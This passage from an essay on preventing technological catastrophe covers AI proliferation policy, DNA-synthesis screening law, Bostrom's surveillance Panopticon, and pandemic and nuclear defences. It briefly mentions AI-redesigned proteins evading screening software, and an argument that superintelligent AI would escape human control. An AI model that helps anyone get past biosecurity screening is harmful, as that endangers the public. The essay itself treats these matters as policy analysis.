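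The main problem is measuring harm. The same amount of computing can produce a school lesson or a fraud, so a tax on computing would discourage both. Liability is more precise, but it requires a victim who can prove a loss. If millions of people slowly stop believing what they read, there may be nobody to sue and no agreed price for the damage.

### Should governments try to stop the spread?

The case for limiting the spread of AI depends on how few organisations can build the best models today. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse, so that terrorists can't get the most dangerous models. They add a form of deterrence between states called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that saw a rival trying to gain overwhelming power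 through AI would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would gain by trying.

The threat of sabotage is partly deterrence by denial, and it suits a technology that relies on large, visible buildings. However, a state has to know what its rival is doing and judge correctly when to act. If it attacks too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project, and if it waits too long, the rival may already have copied the model's weights elsewhere. Sabotage also cannot stop thousands of people from misusing an open model.

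Governments would face strong resistance if they tried to restrict open models. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese ones. Within days, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) ("Over 60 per cent of the AI models companies use are now Chinese, in a year and a half"). The companies had a practical argument as well as a commercial one. When the AI company Hugging Face came under cyberattack, safeguards stopped closed models from helping, so it used an open GLM model to defend itself.

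Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 against trying to stop the spread. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to control ever smaller computers and eventually watch almost everybody. She proposes that they treat the lag before an ability becomes widespread as an *adaptation buffer*, and use it to prepare. Britain has begun similar preparations. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Part of the lab's task is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

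Publishing model weights on a regular timetable could also help defenders prepare by giving them a date to work towards. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies adopt such a timetable for capable models, with independent risk evaluations before release. In return, the companies could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. The proposal is mainly meant to compete with China.

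Toner's approach is persuasive for threats that people can prepare for within the lag, such as many cyberattacks. It is weaker when the defence takes many years to develop or does not exist. Export controls can then be worth having even if they eventually fail, because each month they add to the lag is another month to prepare.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They think governments should focus on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm wherever it comes from. An email filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether it was written by a person or by any AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would make society depend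 on them, so that one failure or theft could do enormous damage.

Resilience is probably the best approach to accumulative harm, and it would be useful even if AI progress stalled. But it usually means recovering from a disaster and learning from it, which is of little use if the first disaster kills a large part of humanity. The argument that AI will be adopted slowly also applies less to attackers, because a criminal can try a new tool without the approvals a hospital or bank would require.

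Others want to halt the development of more powerful AI altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe nobody knows how to control an AI much more intelligent than humans, so it would be deadly no matter who built it or why. If they are right, only one developer has to succeed for everyone to die. Adaptation and resilience would be useless, and so would restricting the technology to responsible companies. They therefore want an international agreement to supervise advanced chips and ban further progress towards such systems.

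Many researchers reject the premise that losing control is nearly certain, but even a 5 per cent chance of human extinction could justify a halt that meant giving up large economic benefits for some years. A halt would give great power to whoever enforced it, and it would become harder to enforce over time. If the cost of training a dangerous model fell by two-thirds a year, the authorities would have to lower the limit on training runs just as quickly, or restrict research into cheaper methods too. Within about six years, a limit that had applied only to billion-dollar projects would have to cover computers that a university department could afford.

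## What would monitoring have to watch, and at what cost?

Monitoring is cheapest, and disturbs the fewest innocent people, when a government has only a few things to watch. The narrowest option is to watch a scarce material, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium and enriched uranium. If a threat needs no such material, the government can watch a service that attackers would have to use, such as the manufacture of DNA to order. If attackers don't need the service, the government can watch a profession whose members have dangerous skills or access. But if ordinary people could do the harm at home with common materials, the government would have to watch everyone.

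### How suppliers check DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that manufacture the sequences they request. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. These companies may therefore be able to stop an attack long before it happens.

*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how Gammack's DNA company and others screen orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus, so a match doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

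Screening works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one already in the database. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some protein sequences that AI had redesigned got past the screening software. The researchers ran the tests only on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies had issued fixes before the study appeared, but somebody will have to keep paying for updates as design tools improve.

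### How many suppliers take part?

Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. The consortium has claimed for years that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That figure measures capacity, not the number of suppliers, and an attacker needs only one small company that doesn't screen orders.

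There seems to be no reliable public count of the suppliers that screen. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

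Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that 90 per cent of those would recognise a particular dangerous order. Then 72 per cent of all suppliers would refuse it, and an attacker who chose one at random would have a 28 per cent chance of success. If refusals had no other consequence, an attacker who tried up to five suppliers would have an 81 per cent chance. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28 per cent. Screening therefore works much better when suppliers report suspicious orders as well as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax.

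Gammack calls voluntary screening an "honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. His company and others are therefore asking for regulation that would require their competitors to screen too.

### What the law requires

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening policy back to voluntary guidance in 2010. An executive order in 2023 made screening a condition of federal research funding, but another in 2025 overturned that requirement and left the rules' future uncertain.

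On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders above a short minimum length with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

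The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can therefore continue without screening, and an attacker is unlikely to seek federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules to regulate synthetic DNA"), reports the reactions of Drew Endy of Stanford University and Kevin Esvelt, among others. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would have enough money for its new duties. Esvelt also welcomed the policy, but worried that someone could divide purchases among several suppliers so that no supplier would see all of them.

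A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would extend screening to all gene-synthesis providers by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require it, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine this bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

The proposal has unusually broad support. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, technologists, national security experts, former White House officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a call for mandatory screening and record-keeping in June 2026. They described screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive ways to improve biosecurity.

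Britain has relied on voluntary guidance, published in October 2024, that asks suppliers to screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad in the meantime, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

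### A few watched suppliers and vetted staff

Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, which would go further than any of these laws. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and the companies could compare orders more easily, which would help detect purchases split among several suppliers.

Concentration might also raise prices by reducing competition, and a fire or cyberattack at one company could hold up research in many countries. The companies would know a great deal about their customers' unpublished work, which would make them attractive to spies. These harms seem modest compared with a pandemic, but they would fall every year on scientists who have done nothing wrong.

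A government can also watch the people who do dangerous work. In the United States, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must assess employees' suitability before giving them access, and federal agencies also vet these employees. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this system. Countries don't coordinate their rules, so a dangerous person can look for a job in a country with laxer checks. The rules also focus on access to physical samples, although information and technology increasingly matter more.

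A background check done at hiring can also go out of date. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, already worked in an Army laboratory when the letters were sent. Bostrom suggests monitoring scientists at work and making it easier for whistleblowers to raise concerns. Colleagues may notice a change that no background check could have predicted, although people who expect to be reported may hide problems they need help with.

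### When laboratories make their own DNA

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company. If nobody supervises their use, screening by suppliers protects only against people who don't have a synthesiser.

The new American policy tries to build screening into the synthesiser itself. According to NTI, a certified synthesiser must refuse any job, even one from the laboratory that owns it, unless a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for working offline.

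王 reports two gaps that worry Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The policy applies only to new machines, and many older ones are already in use. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older ones. Scientists can also alter organisms without making DNA from scratch. A government that watched only synthesis would miss those methods, so it would also have to watch laboratories or the people who work in them.

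Bostrom doubts that the benefits of amateur biology are worth the risk of giving many more people its tools, and he suggests that governments could discourage it through licensing. Licensing would do little against his hypothetical "easy nukes", which could be made from common materials such as glass and metal, because a modern economy can't function if every purchase of these materials requires a background check. Monitoring purchases would also reveal almost nothing, so the authorities would have to monitor what people do with the materials.

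### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" describes what monitoring might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, request a better view, or send a drone or the police.

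People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how such a system could be used.

Whether monitoring would work depends on the weapon. The authorities need to see the preparations, tell them apart from harmless activity, and have enough time to intervene. A year of unusual laboratory work would give them many chances. If someone could make a weapon in an afternoon from objects found in every kitchen, the software would have to recognise the preparations almost immediately.

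Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year, which is less than 1 per cent only if world GDP is above $112 trillion.

When Bostrom published this in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people and a GDP of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of that, slightly more than he claimed. Measured at *purchasing-power parity*, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion, and the system would have cost 0.8 per cent of it. World GDP has since grown to around $120 trillion at market rates and more than $200 trillion at purchasing-power parity, partly because of inflation. The claim now holds on both measures, but only just at market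 rates.

The right measure depends on what the money buys. Market exchange rates are better for cameras and computer chips, which countries import at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers. A world average also doesn't show how unevenly the cost would fall. In a country that produces $700 per person a year, $140 per person is a fifth of GDP.

The $140 is also a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the system would cost. If half of it paid for staff who each cost $14,000 a year, there would be one officer for every 200 people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had a similar ratio, with about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people. But the officers would have to work in shifts, so each one on duty would be responsible for close to a thousand people, and the software would have to do nearly all of the watching.

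Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime, since countries would need fewer police, courts and prisons. That saving depends on how often the software sends police to the wrong person.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass murder, and a test recognises every plotter but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. Few real tests are nearly this good. Suppose also that each false alarm takes an investigator 40 hours to clear. The table shows what would happen if a government applied the test once to everyone in the world, or only to 200,000 people with special access to dangerous technology.

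| Group | People | Expected plotters | Innocent people flagged | Investigators needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8,000 | 8 million | About 180,000 |
| People with special access | 200,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 4 or 5 |

In both groups, the test flags 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. That ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the share of plotters, so it does not depend on how many people the government tests. But the test flags 40,000 times fewer people in the second group, 200 instead of eight million. A handful of investigators could interview 200 people carefully and apologise to them afterwards, which would be impossible in the first group.

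This is the main argument for chokepoints, although testing the 200,000 people would not catch a plotter who didn't need their access. If plotters do need that access and seek it, the ratio of false alarms to plotters also falls. With eight plotters among the 200,000, the test would flag only 25 innocent people for each plotter.

A test that ran continuously would raise far more alarms. If the freedom tags wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, they would produce eight million false alarms a day, or almost three billion a year.

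A false alarm does far more harm if it leads to an arrest than if it leads to a phone call from a DNA company. Bostrom imagines a government that imprisons anyone who appears to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Among people exactly at that threshold, 99 would be innocent for every plotter. He thinks the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter after an attack had ruined a few great cities. A person flagged by the test in the table has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, so even this harsh rule would not allow imprisoning them without more evidence. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of keeping such suspects away from the necessary equipment where possible.

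A second check can reduce false alarms, but it may also let more plotters through. Suppose the first test recognises only 90 per cent of the 8,000 plotters and misses 800. A second, independent test that also recognised 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people would reduce false alarms from eight million to 80,000, but the two tests together would miss about 1,520 plotters. If each plotter could cause a catastrophe, neither one test nor both would come close to the interception rate civilisation would need.

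In a note, Bostrom suggests a second check. The system could send an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities with the recorded person's identity if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. Suppose each citizen wrongly suspects an innocent person 5 per cent of the time and recognises a real plot only 20 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the panel would pass on about 2.8 per cent of the innocent people and 99.8 per cent of the plotters. That would leave about 28 innocent people flagged per plotter instead of 1,000.

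However, people who share a prejudice do not judge independently. If half of the population found a minority's dress or language suspicious, the panel would forward the case of nearly every innocent member of that minority whom the software had flagged.

### Is the protection worth the danger?

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a very destructive invention is one reason to strengthen surveillance, but he does not recommend building the Panopticon. He says other reasons might outweigh this one, and he does not judge the overall balance. He says little about the drawbacks of surveillance because they are well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor.

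The strength of this reason depends on how likely such an invention is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one will devastate civilisation this century, and that surveillance would prevent eight in ten such disasters. Surveillance would then reduce the risk by eight percentage points. If it also added a four-point risk of permanent dictatorship, it would be worthwhile only if the dictatorship were less than twice as bad as the disaster. If the original risk were 1 per cent, surveillance would reduce it by only 0.8 points, and the dictatorship would have to be less than a fifth as bad as the disaster.

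Surveillance makes dictatorship more likely because a ruler can use the tools that find terrorists to find opponents. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everybody condemns, but the same cameras could record a strike meeting. People might also censor themselves without being ordered to. Bostrom expects that if everything people said were recorded, many would become bland and conventional, and those with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives would have nowhere to hide.

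Critics have objected to his priorities as well as his remedy. Ćirković lists several, including Hobson and Corry, who ask in the title of their 2023 article whether "existential security" means safeguarding humanity or globalising power. They worry that almost any exercise of power can look justified when its stated purpose is to save everybody. In a 2021 essay, Liedo and Rueda complain that transhumanist philosophers pay too little attention to social vulnerability, meaning that some people are more exposed to harm because of their circumstances. Surveillance illustrates their point, because the people least able to challenge a false alarm would probably suffer most from it.

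One reply is that good design could make abuse difficult. Bostrom discusses *structured transparency*, in which several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use the system, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. If five bodies must agree and a would-be dictator has an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each, the chance of controlling all five is one in 100,000. But if one party appoints all their members, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. Requiring consent from every body could also delay action in an emergency. If each body had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to answer in time, the chance that at least one failed would be about 23 per cent.

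In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) is horrified by the Panopticon and suspects that there are other ways to prevent catastrophe. But he thinks it worth asking whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while protecting liberties at least as well as they are protected today. By "provably" he means with very strong practical guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, because this leaves obvious room for improvement.

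Nielsen is also surprised that Apple, Google and America's National Security Agency seem to have harmed individuals so little, given how much these organizations know about them. This is weak evidence about the Panopticon. He acknowledges that Apple cannot arrest anyone, and all three work in a country where courts and elections limit what they can do. A surveillance system would be most dangerous after those limits had failed.

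Another possibility is to build the system but leave most of it switched off until a threat appears. Bostrom takes this seriously because the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. The objection is that a future government could switch it on for its own purposes, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. Even if the police respected the law for many years, the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous, or merely frightened, came to power.

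Bostrom answers that refusing to build anything might not avoid this danger. After a terrible attack, a frightened government might hastily build something worse, with fewer safeguards and little opposition. A careful system built in calm times could make that less likely. This is plausible, but such a system could also give the frightened government a head start, since it would only have to remove the safeguards. Bostrom also accepts that others might copy a democratic country's system without its protections.

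Ćirković would rather map possible technologies than watch everybody who might use the dangerous ones. The map would show how each technology depends on others, so that governments could identify dangerous branches in advance and steer research away from them. If it worked, governments could watch a few lines of research instead of eight billion people. But inventions often surprise experts, and a map that marked the easiest routes to mass destruction would itself be dangerous. Nielsen observes that scientists find it seductive to work out such routes, and that merely naming a possibility can help bring it about. The people making the map would have to keep parts of it secret, and a government would have to vet and watch them too.

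## Can defences or delay do the work of monitoring?

A government that doesn't want to watch everybody could try to make attacks less likely to work. This can change how many capable actors there are and how many it takes to devastate civilisation, which both affect how dangerous a technology is. If a vaccine makes a virus harmless, the people who can produce that virus are no longer capable actors, however skilled they are. If cleaner air only slows the virus down, they can still do harm, but it takes more of them to cause a catastrophe on that scale.

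Suppose a single release would kill 1.2 billion people, enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. If better defences cut the toll to 12 million, a hundred releases would have to succeed at about the same time to kill as many people. With one successful release a year, that would practically never happen. But each release would still be a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, so governments would have good reason to prevent them.

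### Why a defence may come late or never

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos gives six reasons to doubt that a defence will eventually appear against every weapon and reduce the number of capable actors to zero.

First, once defenders can counter one weapon, attackers can move on to another, just as hackers keep a stock of unrepaired software flaws. Second, these periods of danger can follow one another for a very long time. If a million different attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, civilisation could be in danger for a million years. The genome of influenza A has about 14,000 letters, and there are about 880 million ways to change two of them. Only a tiny share of these changes would make the virus behave differently, but that could still be many viruses.

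Third, an invention protects people only once they have it. After a surprise attack, scientists have to detect the virus, identify it and develop a remedy, and companies may have to make and deliver billions of doses before it spreads. Fourth, some defences may be impossible in principle. Every known organism adjusts the activity of its genes to its surroundings, so a defence that worked only by removing this ability would be useless. Fifth, somebody has to decide to use the defence in time, and an attacker could interfere with that decision. Finally, an attack could be catastrophic without killing many people if it disrupted services that a crowded world depends on.

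The first two reasons count strongly against vaccines, which usually protect against a particular virus or family of viruses. They count less against filters, which catch small particles whatever virus they carry. Defences that work even when the weapon is unknown are therefore especially valuable.

People may also refuse a defence because they want the technology it blocks. Sotos imagines a future in which hospitals treat cancer with viruses designed for each patient. Perhaps a million people in 200,000 hospitals would engineer viruses every working day. If a treatment used a highly contagious virus, people might refuse a vaccine against it, because the vaccine would stop the treatment from working if they ever needed it.

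Sotos suggests deciding when to start work on a defence by estimating how long the cumulative risk of catastrophe will take to reach 1 per cent. If 10,000 capable actors each have a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, that takes about ten years, so a defence that needs 15 years to develop would be late even if work began immediately.

### Four defences against a pandemic

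A pandemic is a promising case for defence because the virus has to spread. Police may have to stop nearly every release, but after a release nobody has to prevent any particular infection. If each infected person infects R others on average, the outbreak shrinks as long as people prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of the infections that would otherwise occur. For an R of 3, roughly that of the original Covid-19 virus, they have to prevent two-thirds. For an R of 15, similar to measles, they have to prevent 93 per cent. Three mediocre measures that each halve transmission would together reduce an R of 6 to 0.75, provided they work independently. A defence against a single-actor threat can therefore leak, as a carbon tax can, if it acts on the many infections that follow the release.

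In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt is much more worried about deliberate pandemics than about natural ones. He warns that even one virus with a fairly low death rate could do great harm, and someone who released many viruses at once could threaten the stability of civilisation. The scientist interviewed in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* points out that Covid-19 killed less than 1 per cent of the people it infected, yet set global development back by a couple of years. Esvelt wants governments to delay misuse while they build systems that detect new viruses early and prevent nearly all infections.

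Early detection means finding an unexpected virus while few people have it. If infections double every three days, finding the virus ten days sooner cuts the number of people infected when the response begins to about a tenth. Sewage is a good place to look, because infected people shed many viruses whether or not they see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although doctors had diagnosed no cases there, and the health service responded by offering young children a vaccine.

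Those scientists were testing for polio, but to find an unknown virus, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for something unfamiliar that is becoming more common. If one fragment in a hundred million comes from the virus, sequencing a billion fragments will find only about ten of them. An outbreak that began with a thousand people instead of one would also skip the first ten doublings, removing about a month of possible warning.

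Protective equipment has to keep essential workers healthy enough to supply food, water and power while other people stay at home. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitting reusable half-face respirator cuts the particles its wearer inhales by 90%, and a full-face one by 98%. A country with 50 million essential workers could buy each of them a $50 respirator for $2.5 billion, excluding spare filters and storage.

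Protective equipment works less well when people wear it only part of the time. Loeb and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers*, randomly assigned about a thousand health workers to wear one or the other while caring for patients. Covid-19 infected 10.5 per cent of the mask group and 9.3 per cent of the respirator group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the infected workers may have caught it at home or elsewhere in the community. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well reusable respirators would protect people if a deadlier virus frightened them into wearing respirators all day.

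Cleaner indoor air protects people who are not wearing protective equipment. One way to clean it is *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light of a wavelength that kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Eadie and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, released bacteria continuously into a test room and found that far-UVC lamps reduced the amount of bacteria in the air by 98 per cent.

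It is harder to show that cleaner air prevents infections. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested an older kind of germicidal ultraviolet lamp in Australian nursing homes. They recorded slightly fewer infections with the lamps, but their main comparison was not statistically significant. Residents could still infect one another where there were no lamps. To stop a very contagious virus, a country would probably have to clean the air in most of the places where people meet. Researchers would also need more evidence that years of exposure to far-UVC are safe.

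Vaccines have the best record of saving lives, but they may arrive too late. Britain authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in the year that followed. The international vaccine coalition CEPI now aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow. The share of people in the United States with antibodies from an infection rose from about 34 per cent in December 2021 to 58 per cent in February 2022, as the Omicron variant spread.

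Masks and clean air would therefore have to hold back a fast-spreading virus until a vaccine was ready. All four defences look technically possible, but no country has tested them together against a virus designed to spread. R could be high enough that several partial measures would fail to contain it.

### Protection against nuclear explosions

A nuclear explosion does its damage in seconds and doesn't need to spread, so a leaky defence can't stop it at a later stage. Bostrom says the vulnerability in his easy-nukes story would close if somebody found an affordable way to keep explosions from doing unacceptable damage, but he thinks such protection may be impossible. If it is, the world would be permanently vulnerable unless people forgot how to make the bombs.

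Missile defence is the nearest equivalent for nuclear weapons. A system that stopped 90 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still let 100 through, and it could not stop a bomb delivered by lorry. Shelters could save people on the outskirts of a city but not the city itself.

A missile shield could make war more likely. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, recalls that critics of Ronald Reagan's proposed shield feared it would protect the United States from retaliation and so make an American first strike more tempting. A shield that can stop 100 warheads is nearly useless against a full attack with 1,000, since 900 still arrive. But if the other side has only 150 left after suffering a first strike, the shield reduces its retaliation to 50. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, the shield lowers the damage from retaliation from 15 per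 cent of the damage from a full attack to less than 6 per cent. In the earlier model of a nuclear crisis, a leader with this shield would have reason to strike first on a much weaker suspicion of attack.

### Inventing the defence first

In ancient China, the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves. They hoped to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg treats this as an early case of *differential technological development*, the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

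Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, argues that the strategy can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of inventions matters. Suppose a dangerous technique will be available in ten years and a defence against it in 15, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The risk over those five years is 41 per cent. If governments delay the technique by three years, or bring the defence forward by three, the risk falls to 19 per cent.

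Delay does not work if the same research leads to both the technique and the defence, because slowing that research would postpone both and leave the five-year gap unchanged. Nielsen argues in *Which Future?*, a 2026 talk, that a deep enough understanding of nature always has good and bad uses. A biologist who learns to control how a virus evades the immune system may be able to make gene therapy safer, and someone else could use the same knowledge to make a disease worse.

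Blocking an attack is only one way to reduce a danger. The forum essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* quotes a paper by Sandberg, Allan Dafoe and others that also recommends safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. A substitute provides the same benefit without the danger, as when a research reactor switches to uranium unsuitable for bombs.

The strategy also requires some idea of which inventions will be dangerous. Bostrom originally compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour in advance. To allow for some foresight, he suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give a clue to their colour. Some choices seem easy to him, such as avoiding work on biological weapons and developing better ways to monitor disease outbreaks. He also argued in 2019 against developing laser enrichment of uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would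 not make up for the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. The American regulator has now licensed a laser enrichment plant, so his advice has not prevailed even in a case he considered fairly obvious.

Other cases are harder to classify. Nielsen observes that vaccines protect people, but an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could use a disease as a weapon. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk, while many people now regard both as major dangers. Refrigerators provide a real example. Early ones used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs to make them safer. Only decades later did scientists discover what CFCs did to the ozone layer, as Nielsen (2024) recounts in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*

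### Secrecy and restraint

Keeping a discovery secret is another way to gain time. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American scientists later agreed to keep such work out of their journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that they had stopped publishing it, and he wrote to warn Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

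Spies inside the Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. According to Bostrom, the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without the spies. Even perfect secrecy about the American project would therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb only briefly. Bostrom considers censorship at best a temporary measure.

Scientists may do better not to make a discovery in the first place. In December 2024, 38 of them said that nobody should create *mirror bacteria*, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. The human immune system might fail to recognise such bacteria. Some of the 38 had worked towards making them. Restraint was fairly easy in this case, because nobody was expected to succeed for at least a decade and no industry depended on such bacteria.

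The downside of delay is more disputed when research might prevent natural disease. Virologists have collected animal viruses to learn which ones could infect people, partly so that vaccine makers could prepare. Critics such as Esvelt argue that a list of the most dangerous viruses would also be a list of possible weapons. The US Agency for International Development ended its $125 million virus-hunting programme in 2023. If the critics are right, ending it kept some people from becoming capable actors. But the world will be less prepared for a natural pandemic if the cause is a virus that the programme would have found.

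People can also show restraint in what they write. When Nielsen published the text of his 2026 talk, he left out a section on specific viruses. All of it was public knowledge, but he saw no good reason to collect the details in one place. He noted that critics can call a discussion of risk too vague if it omits such details and irresponsible if it includes them.

Bostrom rejects all of these measures as general solutions. Stopping every dangerous invention would require stopping nearly all invention, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Selective restraint fails if nobody foresees the danger or if somebody refuses to avoid it. Delay helps little if an adequate defence is impossible or much harder to develop than the weapon.

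Nielsen thinks Bostrom's 2002 paper was too dismissive of partial bans. He says the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power may have kept some reactor designs from being built, even though no law banned them, by making them expensive to develop. This is a fair reply when delay gives people time to develop a defence. If a single breach is enough for catastrophe and no defence is coming, even a good partial ban only postpones the catastrophe.

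### Defence as an alternative to surveillance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more optimistic about defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc: putting much more effort into technologies such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He argues that people who can protect themselves don't need to give a central authority power over everyone. Mountains helped Switzerland stay free by making it hard to conquer, and he hopes technology can do something similar for the whole world.

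Defences are an attractive alternative to the Panopticon because they can protect people without spying on them. An air filter, for example, collects no information about a strike meeting that police could use. Some defences do involve monitoring, but for microbes instead of crimes. Nielsen describes an idea from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs Red Queen Bio, for a wearable device that would detect biological threats and help the immune system respond in real time. Everybody might wear one, as with Bostrom's freedom tag, but it would not need a camera or microphone.

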